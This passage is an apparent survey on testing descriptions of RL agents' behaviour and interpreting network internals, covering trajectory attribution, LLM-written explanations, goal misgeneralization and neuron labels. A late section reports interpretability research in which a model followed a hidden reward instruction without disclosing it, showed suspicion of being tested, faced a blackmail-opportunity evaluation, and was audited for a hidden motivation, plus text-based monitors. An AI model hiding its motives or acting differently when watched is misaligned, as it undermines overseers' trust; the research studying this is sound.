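| Exploring | 500 | 0.40, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 |

Over all 1,010 moves, the shares are exactly 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, so "crossing lava" matches the agent perfectly, yet removing that cluster changes nothing. "Following walls" has the worst match, but it is the only cluster whose removal changes the agent's favourite move, from down to right. From the match alone, an analyst could fairly write that this step resembles the recorded lava crossings, but not that the agent moved down because it was crossing lava, or that it learned the step from those crossings.

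### Removing trajectories and retraining

*Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories* (2023) uses this kind of removal. Deshmukh and colleagues turn each trajectory into a vector and group similar trajectories. For each group, they train a new policy on all the data except that group, so ten groups require ten new policies. They then attribute a decision to a single group, favouring groups whose removal changes the action a lot but the data as a whole only a little.

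In one example from a seven-by-seven grid, the original agent moves right. Once a group of eight trajectories is removed, all four moves are equally good. The trajectories shown from that group are far from the agent's square, but they could plausibly influence an agent that learns from rewards, because the value of a move depends on what can happen many steps later. A comparison with imitation models can't detect this influence, since it considers only the action each model predicts in the current state.

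Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *‘Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories’*, tried to reproduce the work. They had part of the original code for the grid and none for Seaquest or HalfCheetah, so they wrote those experiments from scratch. They added two more Atari games, Breakout and Q*Bert.

| Claim | Result of the reproduction |
|---|---|
| Removing a group lowers the return the policy expects from the start | Confirmed in the grid, Seaquest and Breakout, but not in HalfCheetah or Q*Bert |
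| Each group shows a recognizable behaviour | Confirmed only in the grid |
| Distant trajectories influence decisions | Confirmed in the grid |
| People can pick out the trajectories behind a decision | Not confirmed |

In the grid, removing one group of data lowered expected return only slightly, from 0.307 to between 0.287 and 0.305. No removal changed the action in more than about 16% of cases on average. These effects may be small because the groups overlap. If two groups both teach an agent to use the gap in the lava, removing either one may change nothing, so the method credits neither. It identifies only the groups that the agent needs when it has all the others, and can miss other groups that taught it the same move.

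To check the claim about recognizable behaviour, Abdel Sadek and colleagues looked for patterns present in more than 90% of a group's trajectories. In the grid, they found the three behaviours that the original work had described: reaching the goal in the top right corner, travelling to the goal from the middle, and falling into lava. With 60 trajectories, all the members of a group also had the same length, so the algorithm may have grouped them partly by length. With 250 trajectories, this pattern disappeared and the three behaviours remained. In Seaquest, they could identify only one of that game's three behaviours, filling up with oxygen. They found none in the other games or in HalfCheetah.

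The evidence on distant trajectories is stronger because a measurement was added to the original examples. In a larger grid, 11 squares by 11, the average distance between a decision and the trajectories that received the credit was above 6 for most decisions. But the groups vary from run to run, and it could take several attempts to reproduce the original example. A decision may therefore get a different explanation when someone repeats the analysis.

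In Seaquest, two of the eight groups together received about a third of the attributions, although removing either one produced an average change in action of zero. Unless these two figures cover different sets of decisions, the method credited groups whose removal did not change the action.

The human study used only the grid. Twenty participants saw four trajectories, two of them from the group credited with the decision. About 72.5% chose one of those two as the best explanation, compared with 50% for guessing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues considered the sample too small to confirm the claim. They also list as a key limitation that the method allows only one group per decision, a restriction that also applies to naming the closest imitation.

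A removal test needs a control, because a policy can change just from having less data or a different random start. Removing the same number of randomly chosen trajectories would show how much change to expect from those causes. Removing segments is also harder to interpret than removing whole trajectories. If an analyst deleted every lava crossing, no remaining run would connect the squares above the lava to a goal, so an agent that learns from rewards would have no reason to head for the gap. Many decisions above the lava could change, and the test would attribute all of them to "crossing lava", including steps that are not crossings.

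### Agents with separate skill modules

Retraining shows which data shaped a policy, but not what inside the policy produces an action. This internal source is easier to study in an agent built from options, the skill modules that Sutton and colleagues defined. Without retraining, an engineer can look up which option was running when the agent moved down, replace that option's policy, restart the agent in the same state with the same option selected, and see whether it still moves down. If the choice of move is partly random, the engineer has to repeat the test and compare how often each move occurs.

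The skill that most closely imitates the agent's behavior may differ from the one recorded in the log. Suppose an agent has only two options, "following walls" and "exploring", with the probabilities in the table of three clusters, and selects each half the time on this square. Its overall probabilities are (0.60, 0.30, 0.10). An analyst who sees only those probabilities would attribute every move to "crossing lava", a skill this agent doesn't have. With the log, an analyst can also tell apart two options that prescribe the same move, which is impossible by comparing actions in that state.

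Replacing an option tests whether the module produced the step, but not why the agent selected that module. To find out why, the engineer would have to change the state or the higher-level policy and see which option the agent then selects. Even a correct log can be uninformative, because if one option has learned to do the whole task, like the single all-purpose skills that Fu and colleagues tried to avoid, every entry in the log will be the same module.

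## When several descriptions fit the same behaviour

When an agent keeps no log of its skills, an analyst must infer them from its behaviour, and a single move may fit two skills equally well. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) studies such moves in a simulated rescue. In a grid of 20 rooms, an engineer agent clears rubble and a medic agent rescues victims, some of them hidden under the rubble. In one example, the engineer is in the top row and moves east. This move fits both an engineer that clears rubble as soon as it finds any and one that explores every room before clearing anything, and the two would differ only in their next moves.

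Zhang and colleagues wrote the agents' rules by hand, so they knew the strategy behind every move. They had a language model explain the moves and checked whether it named the right strategy.

### From a decision tree to an explanation

Their method has three steps:

1. Train a decision tree to imitate the agent. The tree is a surrogate model that reaches an action through a series of yes-or-no tests. It first copies the agent's recorded actions, then plays the game itself. The agent supplies the action it would have taken in each state the tree reaches, and these examples go into the next round of training.
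2. For the decision in question, follow the tree from the top down to the action and list the tests along the way, such as whether room (2, 2) contains rubble.
3. Give a language model this path, the action, a description of the game and three worked examples, one for each strategy in the study. The model then writes the explanation.

The two engineers have different paths for the same move east. The exploring engineer's path mostly tests whether rooms are still unexplored, while the other engineer's path tests for rubble. If a path has no rubble tests, a language model can infer that the agent is ignoring rubble it could clear. This information comes from the agent's decisions in many other states, which shaped the tree, rather than from the move alone.

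For comparison, Zhang and colleagues replaced the path with a sample of the agent's other states and actions, or gave only the current state. They also tested agents that walk a fixed route and ignore rubble and victims. The table shows how often GPT-4's explanations named the right strategy. The first two rows cover only ambiguous moves.

| True strategy | With the path | With sampled states and actions | With the current state only |
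|---|---|---|---|
| Clear rubble and rescue first | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Explore first | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Walk a fixed route | 80% | 5% | 0% |

Without the path, GPT-4 tended to describe every agent as a rescuer. If the study had included only rescuing agents, 70% would have looked like a respectable score for a model given no information about the agent's other decisions. The results for exploring agents showed that GPT-4 was relying on an assumption that agents were rescuers.

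Each figure for the ambiguous moves comes from only 20 decisions, so the true rate could be as high as 17% for a score of 0% and as low as 68% for a score of 90%. The gap for exploring agents is still far too large to be chance, but the gap between 90% and 70% for rescuing agents could easily be. The path was also written in English sentences, while the states were rows of ones and zeros, so some of the path's advantage may come from being easier to read.

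The method also depends on how well the tree imitates the agent. The tree chose the same action as the exploring engineer 83% of the time, but matched the agents in Pacman and another small grid world only 78% and 75% of the time. Zhang and colleagues generate an explanation only when the tree and the agent choose the same action. This precaution is sensible but gives little protection in ambiguous states, where a tree that had learned the wrong strategy would still choose the same action. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations may not represent the agent's decision process. Hand-written rules are probably easier to capture in a tree than a trained network's policy.

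### Wrong without any invented facts

*Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that, depending on the kind of decision, 0% to 15% of explanations written with the path contained a hallucination, compared with 12% to 60% of those written from the current state alone.

For ambiguous moves by exploring agents, however, the hallucination rates were fairly close, at 15% and 22%. The explanations without the path all named the wrong strategy, so more than three quarters of them were wrong without containing a hallucination. An explanation could contain the correct positions of the engineer and the rubble, and a sensible inference that the engineer was moving closer to the rubble, but still be wrong about why it moved. Checking the stated facts would not reveal this error. In a small part of the same study, people also often assumed that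 the agents were rescuers.

Correct predictions don't guarantee that a model has identified the agent's strategy either. For the fixed-route agents, GPT-4 predicted the next action 65% of the time when given sampled states and actions, and 40% of the time when given the path, but it named the strategy far more often with the path. The samples showed that the agent moved north and south, which was enough to guess its next step but not to recognize that it was ignoring the rescue.

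### How much one move can tell a reader

Bayes' rule shows why the move east can't settle the question. Suppose a reader starts with a probability of 0.8 that the engineer clears rubble first and 0.2 that it explores first. After a move, the probability of each strategy is proportional to

starting probability × probability of the move under that strategy

Suppose both strategies would produce the move with probability 0.9. Multiplying their starting probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2, by 0.9 gives 0.72 and 0.18. Dividing each by their sum, 0.90, gives 0.8 and 0.2 again, so the reader would be as unsure as before, even after a hundred such moves.

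Now suppose the engineer leaves a room without clearing its rubble. An engineer that clears rubble first would do this with probability 0.05, and one that explores first would do it with probability 0.9. Multiplying these by the reader's earlier probabilities for the two strategies, 0.8 and 0.2, gives 0.04 and 0.18, so the probability that the engineer explores first rises to 0.18 / 0.22, or about 0.82. If the reader had started out 99% sure that the engineer clears rubble first, one such move would raise the probability of exploring first to only 15%, and a second would raise it to 77%.

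The calculation compares only the strategies on the reader's list. An engineer following a fixed route would also walk past the rubble, but a reader who had not thought of that strategy would be 82% sure that the engineer was exploring. If the reader starts with probabilities of 0.8 for rescue, 0.1 for exploration and 0.1 for a fixed route that makes the move certain, the probabilities after the move are 0.17, 0.39 and 0.43. The fixed route is then the most probable strategy, though far from certain.

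A more capable language model could therefore do better with the sampled states and actions if the sample includes moves on which the strategies differ. Given only the current state and one ambiguous move, it could at best name both strategies.

### Newer models and longer records

Models newer than GPT-4 seem to make better use of evidence. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, gave several models a planning problem, a list of possible goals and some of an agent's actions in order. The models had to assign each goal a probability, and an answer counted as correct if no goal got a higher probability than the true one.

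The comparison program uses landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a goal must include. It scores each goal by the share of its landmarks that the agent has completed. In the grid room, the step through the gap would be a landmark for both goals, so seeing the agent take it would not help tell them apart.

| Method | 10% of actions shown | 50% shown | All shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 36% | 45% |
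| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 45% | 79% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 77% | 97% |
| Landmarks | 45% | 69% | 99% |

GPT-4o did no better with the whole plan than with a tenth of it. Gusmão and colleagues interpret this as a sign that it relied on general knowledge about which goals are likely, which resembles GPT-4's assumption that everyone is a rescuer. GPT-5.4 improved a good deal when shown more of the plan, but reached only 54% in the hardest domain with every action shown. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, scored high early on partly because it guessed more goals. With a tenth of the actions, it returned 4.9 goals on average, compared with 1.3 for the landmark program.

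These models chose from a list of goals, so the study doesn't show whether they would propose a fixed route unprompted. Longer records don't always show which description is right, either. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), the best model named an agent's goal correctly 14% of the time after a tenth of the path, 59% after nine tenths, and 56% after the complete path.

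### Why two descriptions can fit

More evidence helps with some kinds of ambiguity but not with others.

| Source of the ambiguity | Example | Would more runs of the same kind settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Vague words | "Searching for rubble" could mean exploring rooms or going to known rubble | No, someone has to define the words |
| Different levels of detail | "Going to a goal" and "going to the right-hand goal" | They may both be true |
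| Goal or habit | "Heading for the goal" and "following the usual route" | Only if the usual route sometimes leads away from the goal |
| Features that always occur together | "Going to the coin" and "going to the end of the level" | No, because the runs never separate the two |

A vague description is hard to refute, but it also predicts little. Comparing how probable each description makes the agent's moves gives a specific description more credit when its predictions are correct. Suppose "moving around" gives each of the four moves in the grid room a probability of 0.25, while "crossing the lava" gives "down" a probability of 0.9 near the gap. Each step down then favours "crossing the lava" by a factor of 3.6, and five such steps favour it by a factor of about 600. If the agent steps sideways instead, "crossing the lava" gives that move a probability of only about 0.03, so the step favours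 "moving around" by a factor of 7.5.

Zhang and colleagues scored explanations at three levels of detail. When an exploring agent was more than one step from its target, explanations written with the path named the strategy 90% of the time, the type of target 75% of the time, and the exact room only 25% of the time. "It is exploring" may therefore be well supported when "it is going to room (0, 4)" is not. Adding a detail to a description can never make it more probable, even though it may make it more convincing.

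*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found this problem in explanations of network components. The three proprietary models it tested, including GPT-5.4, almost always gave explanations that their observations supported. The smaller open model often started from a valid general observation, then added specific mechanisms without evidence.

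In a study by Arghal and colleagues, a language-model agent did a task in which a key opened a door on the way to the goal. It collected the key, unlocked the door and reached the goal in every run. Those runs fit both "it fetches the key to open the door" and "it fetches keys". In another task, the agent picked up a useless key, which is evidence that its attraction to keys didn't depend on a door. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

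An observer can often choose between descriptions of an animal's behaviour by making a reasonable guess about its motives. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most situations, so an observer can infer an animal's beliefs from its actions. A language model's drives, if it has any, are much less clear. People disagree about the prior probabilities, so they can draw different conclusions from the same behaviour.

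### Features that always occur together

The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin are the best-known example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a goal that looks correct during training but later proves wrong. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes this from misspecification, where the designers reward the wrong thing. The CoinRun reward was correct, since the agents received it only for collecting the coin.

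On levels with the coin at the end, the descriptions "going to the coin" and "going to the end" assign about the same probability as each other to any given move, so the ratio of their probabilities stays near 1 however many runs an analyst records.

Later work tries to stop agents from learning the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) separates levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy, such as the end of the level, from levels that don't. If one level in 1,000 has the coin somewhere else and the agent misses it there, the agent loses only 0.1% of its average return, so ordinary training puts little pressure on it to change. Regret is the difference between the best possible return on a level and the agent's own return. Minimax regret training aims to minimise the largest regret on any level, which directs training to the rare levels where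 the agent misses the coin. The study found that this approach reduced the problem.

The study also measured how well agents did at the proxy goal on distinguishing levels. Agents that did badly at the intended goal tended to do well at the proxy, although no one had trained them on it. They were therefore pursuing a different goal, not just failing at the intended one. In one game, a mouse collects keys to open chests. The distinguishing levels had at most three chests within reach, so a mouse carrying more than three keys was probably collecting them for their own sake.

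### Looking inside the network

Examining the network itself may not settle the remaining cases. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that this can also leave several possible explanations. With behaviour alone, the problem is underspecification, because different explanations can account for the same inputs and outputs. With a network's internal causes, the problem is overdetermination, because several mechanisms may each be enough to produce the behaviour. The paper's title refers to a brain-imaging experiment in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish.

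The paper defines an explanatory task by three choices: which questions an explanation e has to answer, which explanations are allowed, and how to measure error. The average error is

L(e) = E[ D(true answer to q, answer to q according to e) ]

where q is a question drawn from the chosen set and D measures the difference between the answers. The task is identifiable if exactly one allowed explanation has the lowest average error.

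A tiny network in the paper shows how this can fail. Its input X is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, both copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Switching off either unit alone leaves the output unchanged, so the explanations "A does it", "B does it" and "A and B both do it" all fit the network's behaviour perfectly. Choosing the simplest explanation would rule out "A and B both do it", even though it describes the whole network, and would still leave A and B tied.

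Two further experiments separate them. If A is set to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but "B does it" predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out "A does it" in the same way, which leaves only "both". More experiments can rule out more explanations but can't bring back one that has failed. In a large network, however, it is hard to know in advance which experiments will separate the candidates.

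In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the candidate explanations for real networks small enough to search. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that reproduced its behaviour perfectly on their own. Each circuit had an average of 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates. They also took two possible algorithms, searched the network for places that behaved like either one under intervention, and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

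In a larger set of experiments, no network had exactly one interpretation of this kind. The median number rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. These are toy networks, and the results may not carry over to large ones. However, Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that recognizes handwritten digits.

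Internal evidence can still rule out some explanations that behaviour can't. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, built networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Some sort the list first, while others count and look for duplicates. All were at least 96% accurate, so their answers barely distinguish them, but a comparison of their internal activity does. On a scale where 1 means the comparison can't distinguish two sets of networks, networks using different sorting methods scored 0.43 on average, while sorting networks compared with counting networks scored 0.01.

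### When descriptions truly conflict

The sorting methods use different steps, but "it sorts the list" is true of all of them. This supports a common reply to the problem, that descriptions at different levels can all be correct. For example, "the engineer is moving east", "it is going to an unexplored room" and "it explores before clearing rubble" may all be true of one move.

Méloux and colleagues accept this reply but limit its scope. By their definition, two explanations conflict if they have the same purpose and simplify the network in the same way, yet propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The 85 circuits conflict by this definition, because each is supposed to be the part of the network that computes XOR.

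Two descriptions of an agent's priorities conflict if they predict different actions in the same situation. For example, "explores first" and "clears rubble first" predict different actions in a room with rubble, so they can't both be right about the same engineer at the same time. "Crossing lava" and "going to a goal" don't conflict if the agent crosses the lava on the way to the goal. Two claims about what a network computes can conflict even if they predict the same action in every state, as when one says the network sorts and the other says it counts.

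An explanation that names several causes should also specify how they are related. In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) requires this of language models that explain human decisions. The causes may compete as alternatives, work together, form steps in one process, or apply to different people. An account that lists exploration, rubble and habit without specifying how they are related will fit almost anything the engineer does next.

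Whether it matters which description is true depends on the question. A pragmatist can reasonably use either one to work out where the engineer is going now, since both strategies give the same answer, but not to predict whether the engineer will stop at the next pile of rubble. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a similar view. No explanation is correct for every purpose, but once someone has fixed the question, the allowed explanations and the measure of error, which ones fit best is an objective matter.

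If several descriptions fit equally well, the paper recommends reporting all of them. For the engineer's move east, an honest explanation would be "This move fits both clearing rubble first and exploring first." If the tree's path is available, the explanation can add that the engineer's other decisions favour exploring.

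## Testing a description against the agent

When two descriptions both fit, an analyst who can still run the agent can use three tests to compare each description with the agent's behaviour. The tests support different claims.

| Test | Procedure | Claim that a pass can support |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | A judge who has only the description picks the cluster's segments out of a mixed set | What happened in these segments and what sets them apart |
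| Prediction | The judge uses the description to forecast the agent's actions in states that nobody used to write it | What the agent will do next in similar situations |
| Intervention | An experimenter changes something so that rival descriptions forecast different actions | What the agent aims at or what caused an action, or what the network computes if the change is inside the network |

The tests are ordered from weakest to strongest, but a description can pass a stronger test and fail a weaker one. "Heads for a goal" might remain accurate when an experimenter moves the goals, yet fail to distinguish lava crossings from other segments because it fits many of those too.

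### Picking out the segments

Suppose a judge, either a person or a language model, receives 1,000 segments from the grid room in random order. The lava-crossing cluster contains 100 of them, and its description is "moves towards the goal". The judge accepts 300 segments as fitting the description, and 95 of those belong to the cluster.

Recall = 95 / 100 = 0.95

Precision = 95 / 300 ≈ 0.32

A description that is too vague produces high recall and low precision, while one that is too narrow produces the opposite. For example, if "enters the gap from the left" leads the judge to accept only 40 segments, 38 of them correctly, recall is 0.38 and precision is 0.95.

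Overall accuracy would hide the problem. With the vague description, the judge correctly labels 95 accepted segments and 695 rejected ones, or 79% of the total, while a judge who rejected every segment would be right 90% of the time.

Precision also depends on the mix of segments. The judge wrongly accepted 205 of the 900 segments from other clusters, about 23%. If the test had included only 100 such segments, the judge would have wrongly accepted about 23 at the same rate, and precision would have been 0.81 for the same description. A fair test therefore keeps the proportions found in the recordings and includes the most similar clusters. In such a test, the name "Exploration Variety", which three Seaquest clusters share, would have low precision. If the three clusters were equally large and the judge accepted all their segments and no others, the name would have a recall of 1 and a precision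 of 0.33 for each cluster.

A recognition test can't support every word of a description. "Carefully passes through the gap" would probably score the same as "passes through the gap", since the judge can find the right segments without the adverb. An analyst can check which claims the test supports by deleting one at a time and repeating the test. If the score stays the same, the test doesn't support the deleted claim.

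### A description as a number

"The agent crosses the lava" doesn't specify from which squares or how often, so it is hard to say which forecasts would count against it. The behaviour measure m(π) in *BXRL* can make such a sentence precise. Rachum and colleagues require a behaviour to consist of actions, recur across episodes, come in degrees, and apply only to certain states or kinds of action. An analyst writing a measure therefore has to choose the states, the actions and a way of combining their probabilities.

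One of their examples is tailgating, or driving too close to the vehicle ahead:

m(π) = the average of 1 − π(slower | o)

Here o is what the agent observes, and the average covers a fixed set of observations in which the agent's car is close behind another. If the agent slows down with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 in three such observations, m is 0.8. The description "the agent tailgates" could then become the prediction that m will be above 0.7 on 50 new observations of this kind, and an m of 0.4 would refute it.

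A precise number can still measure the wrong thing. This measure treats a low probability of slowing down behind another car as tailgating, so it would class a car that almost always changes lanes instead as a heavy tailgater. Adding the probabilities of speeding up and of continuing unchanged would avoid this mistake.

Rachum and colleagues define measures using only the agent's action probabilities, not consequences such as crashes. An analyst can therefore compute a measure without new runs and calculate how a small change in the network would alter it. For a simulated highway, they built a collision measure from six situations in which the agent had moved left, moved right or sped up and then crashed within two time steps. The measure averages the probabilities of those dangerous actions. Because they picked situations that had ended in a crash, a high score would show that the agent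 tends to repeat those mistakes, but not that it crashes often. To test the description "the agent drives into other cars", an analyst would need to choose situations without looking at what the agent did in them.

Overtaking is harder to measure because agents may pull out at different distances from the car ahead and because overtaking, like crossing the lava, takes several actions in order. If an agent makes the expected move with probability 0.9 at each of five steps, the average is 0.9, but the chance that it makes all five is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The average is therefore the wrong measure for a claim that the agent usually completes the crossing.

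*BXRL* sets out a problem and includes no user studies. Rachum and colleagues analyse how three existing explanation methods could target a behaviour measure, but don't implement them. One proposal is to search for the smallest change to a policy that would lower a measure to a chosen level. For the collision measure, the result might be a policy that slows down instead of speeding up when another car is close ahead and otherwise drives as before.

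A measure tests the analyst's reading of a description. To test the description itself, the analyst can give it to a judge who has never seen the agent and ask the judge to predict the agent's next move in new states. If the judge predicts poorly, the description is either wrong or too vague for someone else to use.

### Changing the situation

Rachum and colleagues also define contrastive measures, which put a number on "why this rather than that":

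m(π) = π(a | o_P) − π(a | o_Q)

This measure compares the probability of the same action in two situations. For the claim that the agent stepped down because a goal lay beyond the gap, o_P could be the normal room and o_Q the same room without goals. If the probability of "down" falls from 0.97 to 0.95, the measure is 0.02, and the goals make almost no difference to this step. If it falls to 0.30, the measure is 0.67, which is good evidence for the claim.

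Another version keeps the situation fixed and subtracts the probability of one action from that of another. The difference shows how strongly the agent prefers "down" to "right", but not what produces the preference, because nothing in the situation has changed.

Testing a claim about a whole skill requires complete runs. Suppose the gap was in the middle column in every training room. Then "goes through the gap" and "goes down the middle column" both fit all the recordings. To distinguish them, the experimenter moves the gap two columns to the right and runs the agent 100 times.

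| Result in most runs | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The agent uses the new gap | "Goes through the gap" was right, and "goes down the middle column" was wrong |
| The agent walks into the lava in the middle column | "Goes down the middle column" was right |
| The agent wanders above the lava | Neither forecast was right, and the new room may be too unfamiliar |

The last result is possible because a trained policy can behave arbitrarily in situations that did not occur in training. Rachum and colleagues list this as a difficulty for their measures. A smaller change, such as moving the gap by one column, might still distinguish between the two descriptions without making the agent behave arbitrarily.

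The experimenter should write down what each description predicts before starting the runs. Otherwise, a description such as "looks for a way across" could be counted as correct whether the agent finds the new gap or wanders.

### Labels for neurons

Researchers have tested descriptions of single neurons in language models more thoroughly than descriptions of trained agents' skills. A neuron's activity on any passage is a number, so a program can check a label such as "legal terms" against thousands of passages.

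*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills et al., 2023) introduced a method that later work followed. GPT-4 wrote a label for a neuron after seeing passages and the neuron's activity on them. A model then predicted the neuron's activity on text from the label alone, and the score measured how closely the predicted and real activity agreed. Because this tests only prediction, a label can score well by describing something that merely correlates with what the neuron responds to.

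Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested these labels more strictly. They measured recall and precision by checking whether a neuron responded to all the texts its label covered and to no others. They also intervened on neurons to test whether those neurons affected how the model handled the concept in the label. Even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates, and the interventions showed little or no causal effect.

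More recent results are better. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to a model's output, partly using automated descriptions. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering a model's behaviour, the neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

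The steering result is evidence of a causal role, which the labels in the 2023 study mostly lacked. But Shone and Dunlap were looking for neurons useful for a particular purpose, whereas Huang and colleagues were checking existing labels. A search for useful neurons can find some good ones even if many labels are poor. The descriptions were also only one of several aids used to choose the neurons, so the result can't be attributed to them alone.

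### Turning internal activity into text and back

A label describes one neuron across many texts, while a natural language autoencoder describes a model's internal activity at one moment. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the method on Anthropic's Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). The method works on an activation h, the list of numbers at one layer of the model for one token, which is a word or part of a word.

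1. A copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives h and writes an explanation.
2. A shortened copy, the reconstructor, receives only the explanation and produces an estimate ĥ.
3. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖².

The score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing h̄ would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the explanations carried most of the variation between activations but lost 20% to 40% of it.

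The text can be false even when the reconstruction is good. The two copies could use ordinary-looking sentences as a private code, conveying information through the choice or order of words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the text's ordinary meaning.

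The verbalizer's training also helps it sound plausible. It first learned to imitate summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written from the text alone. The researchers had asked Opus to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each passage. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

#### Edits to the explanation

The strongest evidence comes from changing an explanation and watching the model. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, the explanation mentioned "rabbit", which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the explanation, along with related words such as "carrots". They ran the original and edited texts through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation:

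h_new = h + α‖h‖ × (ĥ_edited − ĥ_original) / ‖ĥ_edited − ĥ_original‖

The constant α sets the size of the change. With a large enough α, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. A simpler explanation than a changed plan is that adding "mouse" to the internal activity might just make the word more likely.

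A further experiment ruled out that possibility. A user asked for a random odd number, but a hidden instruction contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, the model gave odd numbers more often than it did without the edit or with a random vector added instead. The edit did not favour the word for any particular number. The behaviour itself depends on small details of the prompt, though, and did not appear when they tried the experiment through Anthropic's public interface.

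#### Suspicions of being tested

Nobody can look up whether a model believes that it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the explanations changed when that belief ought to change. They took explanations at 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing suspicion if any of the 50 did. The count changed in the expected direction under three kinds of comparison:

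- Test transcripts generally showed more suspicion than transcripts of real use.
- Steering the model's internal activity towards or away from the idea of a test raised or lowered the count on all six evaluations in the main experiment.
- Rewriting test prompts to be more realistic lowered the count or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

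According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), explanations showed suspicion on 26% of problems from a well-known coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations with users who had allowed training on their data. These percentages help compare situations but don't measure how often the model is suspicious. With explanations for 50 tokens per transcript, a grader that wrongly flagged one explanation in 1,000 would mistakenly count about 5% of transcripts as suspicious (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The method can also miss suspicion. In a test that gives the model an opportunity for blackmail, it found less suspicion than the model had openly expressed, apparently because the 50 tokens often missed the relevant passage.

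#### Remaining errors

The explanations often contain false statements about the text the model has read. In the rabbit example, one quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. The rate of such errors stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were right more often than names, quotations and other details, and that statements that recurred at several nearby tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. On average, deleting a true statement also damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual statements.

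All these checks concern statements about the text, which a reader can verify. The results may not hold for statements about the model's thinking, which are the reason for using the method. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it could infer something sensible that the activation doesn't contain. The researchers therefore treat an explanation as a source of hypotheses and look for other evidence. For instance, when an early version of Opus answered an English prompt in Russian, the explanations suggested that it took the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers then found training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not.

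Anthropic also tested whether the explanations help an AI auditor discover why a model trained to have a hidden motivation behaved oddly. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the explanations and less than 3% of the time without them.

By December 2026, Anthropic was using tools that translate a model's internal activity into text as a basis for production monitors. But Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, considers the tools not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The need for them is growing because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

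### Controls

A description's score is hard to interpret unless the analyst knows what a useless description would score. Suppose a judge predicts the agent's move in 200 new states from the lava-crossing cluster.

| What the judge receives | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| The cluster's own description, "passes through the gap" | 160 (80%) |
| The description of a neighbouring cluster, "follows walls" | 150 (75%) |
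| No description | 146 (73%) |

A judge who knows that the room contains lava and goals can guess most moves without a description, much as GPT-4 often guessed the rescuers' strategy in the rescue experiment. The judge scores 80% with the right description, only seven percentage points more than with no description and five more than with the wrong one. With 200 states, a gap of five points could easily be chance.

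An analyst can extend the swap to every cluster. The 12 clusters in the grid room give 12 × 12 = 144 pairings of a description with a cluster, and each description should score best on its own cluster. A vague description will score about equally well on many clusters. Swaps between similar clusters are the hardest test, since almost any description of lava crossings will beat "stuck at a wall" on a cluster of lava crossings.

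#### Random agents and untrained networks

To see how much the procedure finds when there is no skill, the analyst records an agent that picks its moves at random, then cuts, clusters, describes and tests its behaviour in the same way. Some of its clusters may well pass the recognition test, because even random movement includes stretches beside a wall that are easy to recognize. Passing would show that the descriptions fit the segments, but not that the agent had learned anything. Expert scoring has the same weakness, since SySLLM's summary of a random agent scored high on precision.

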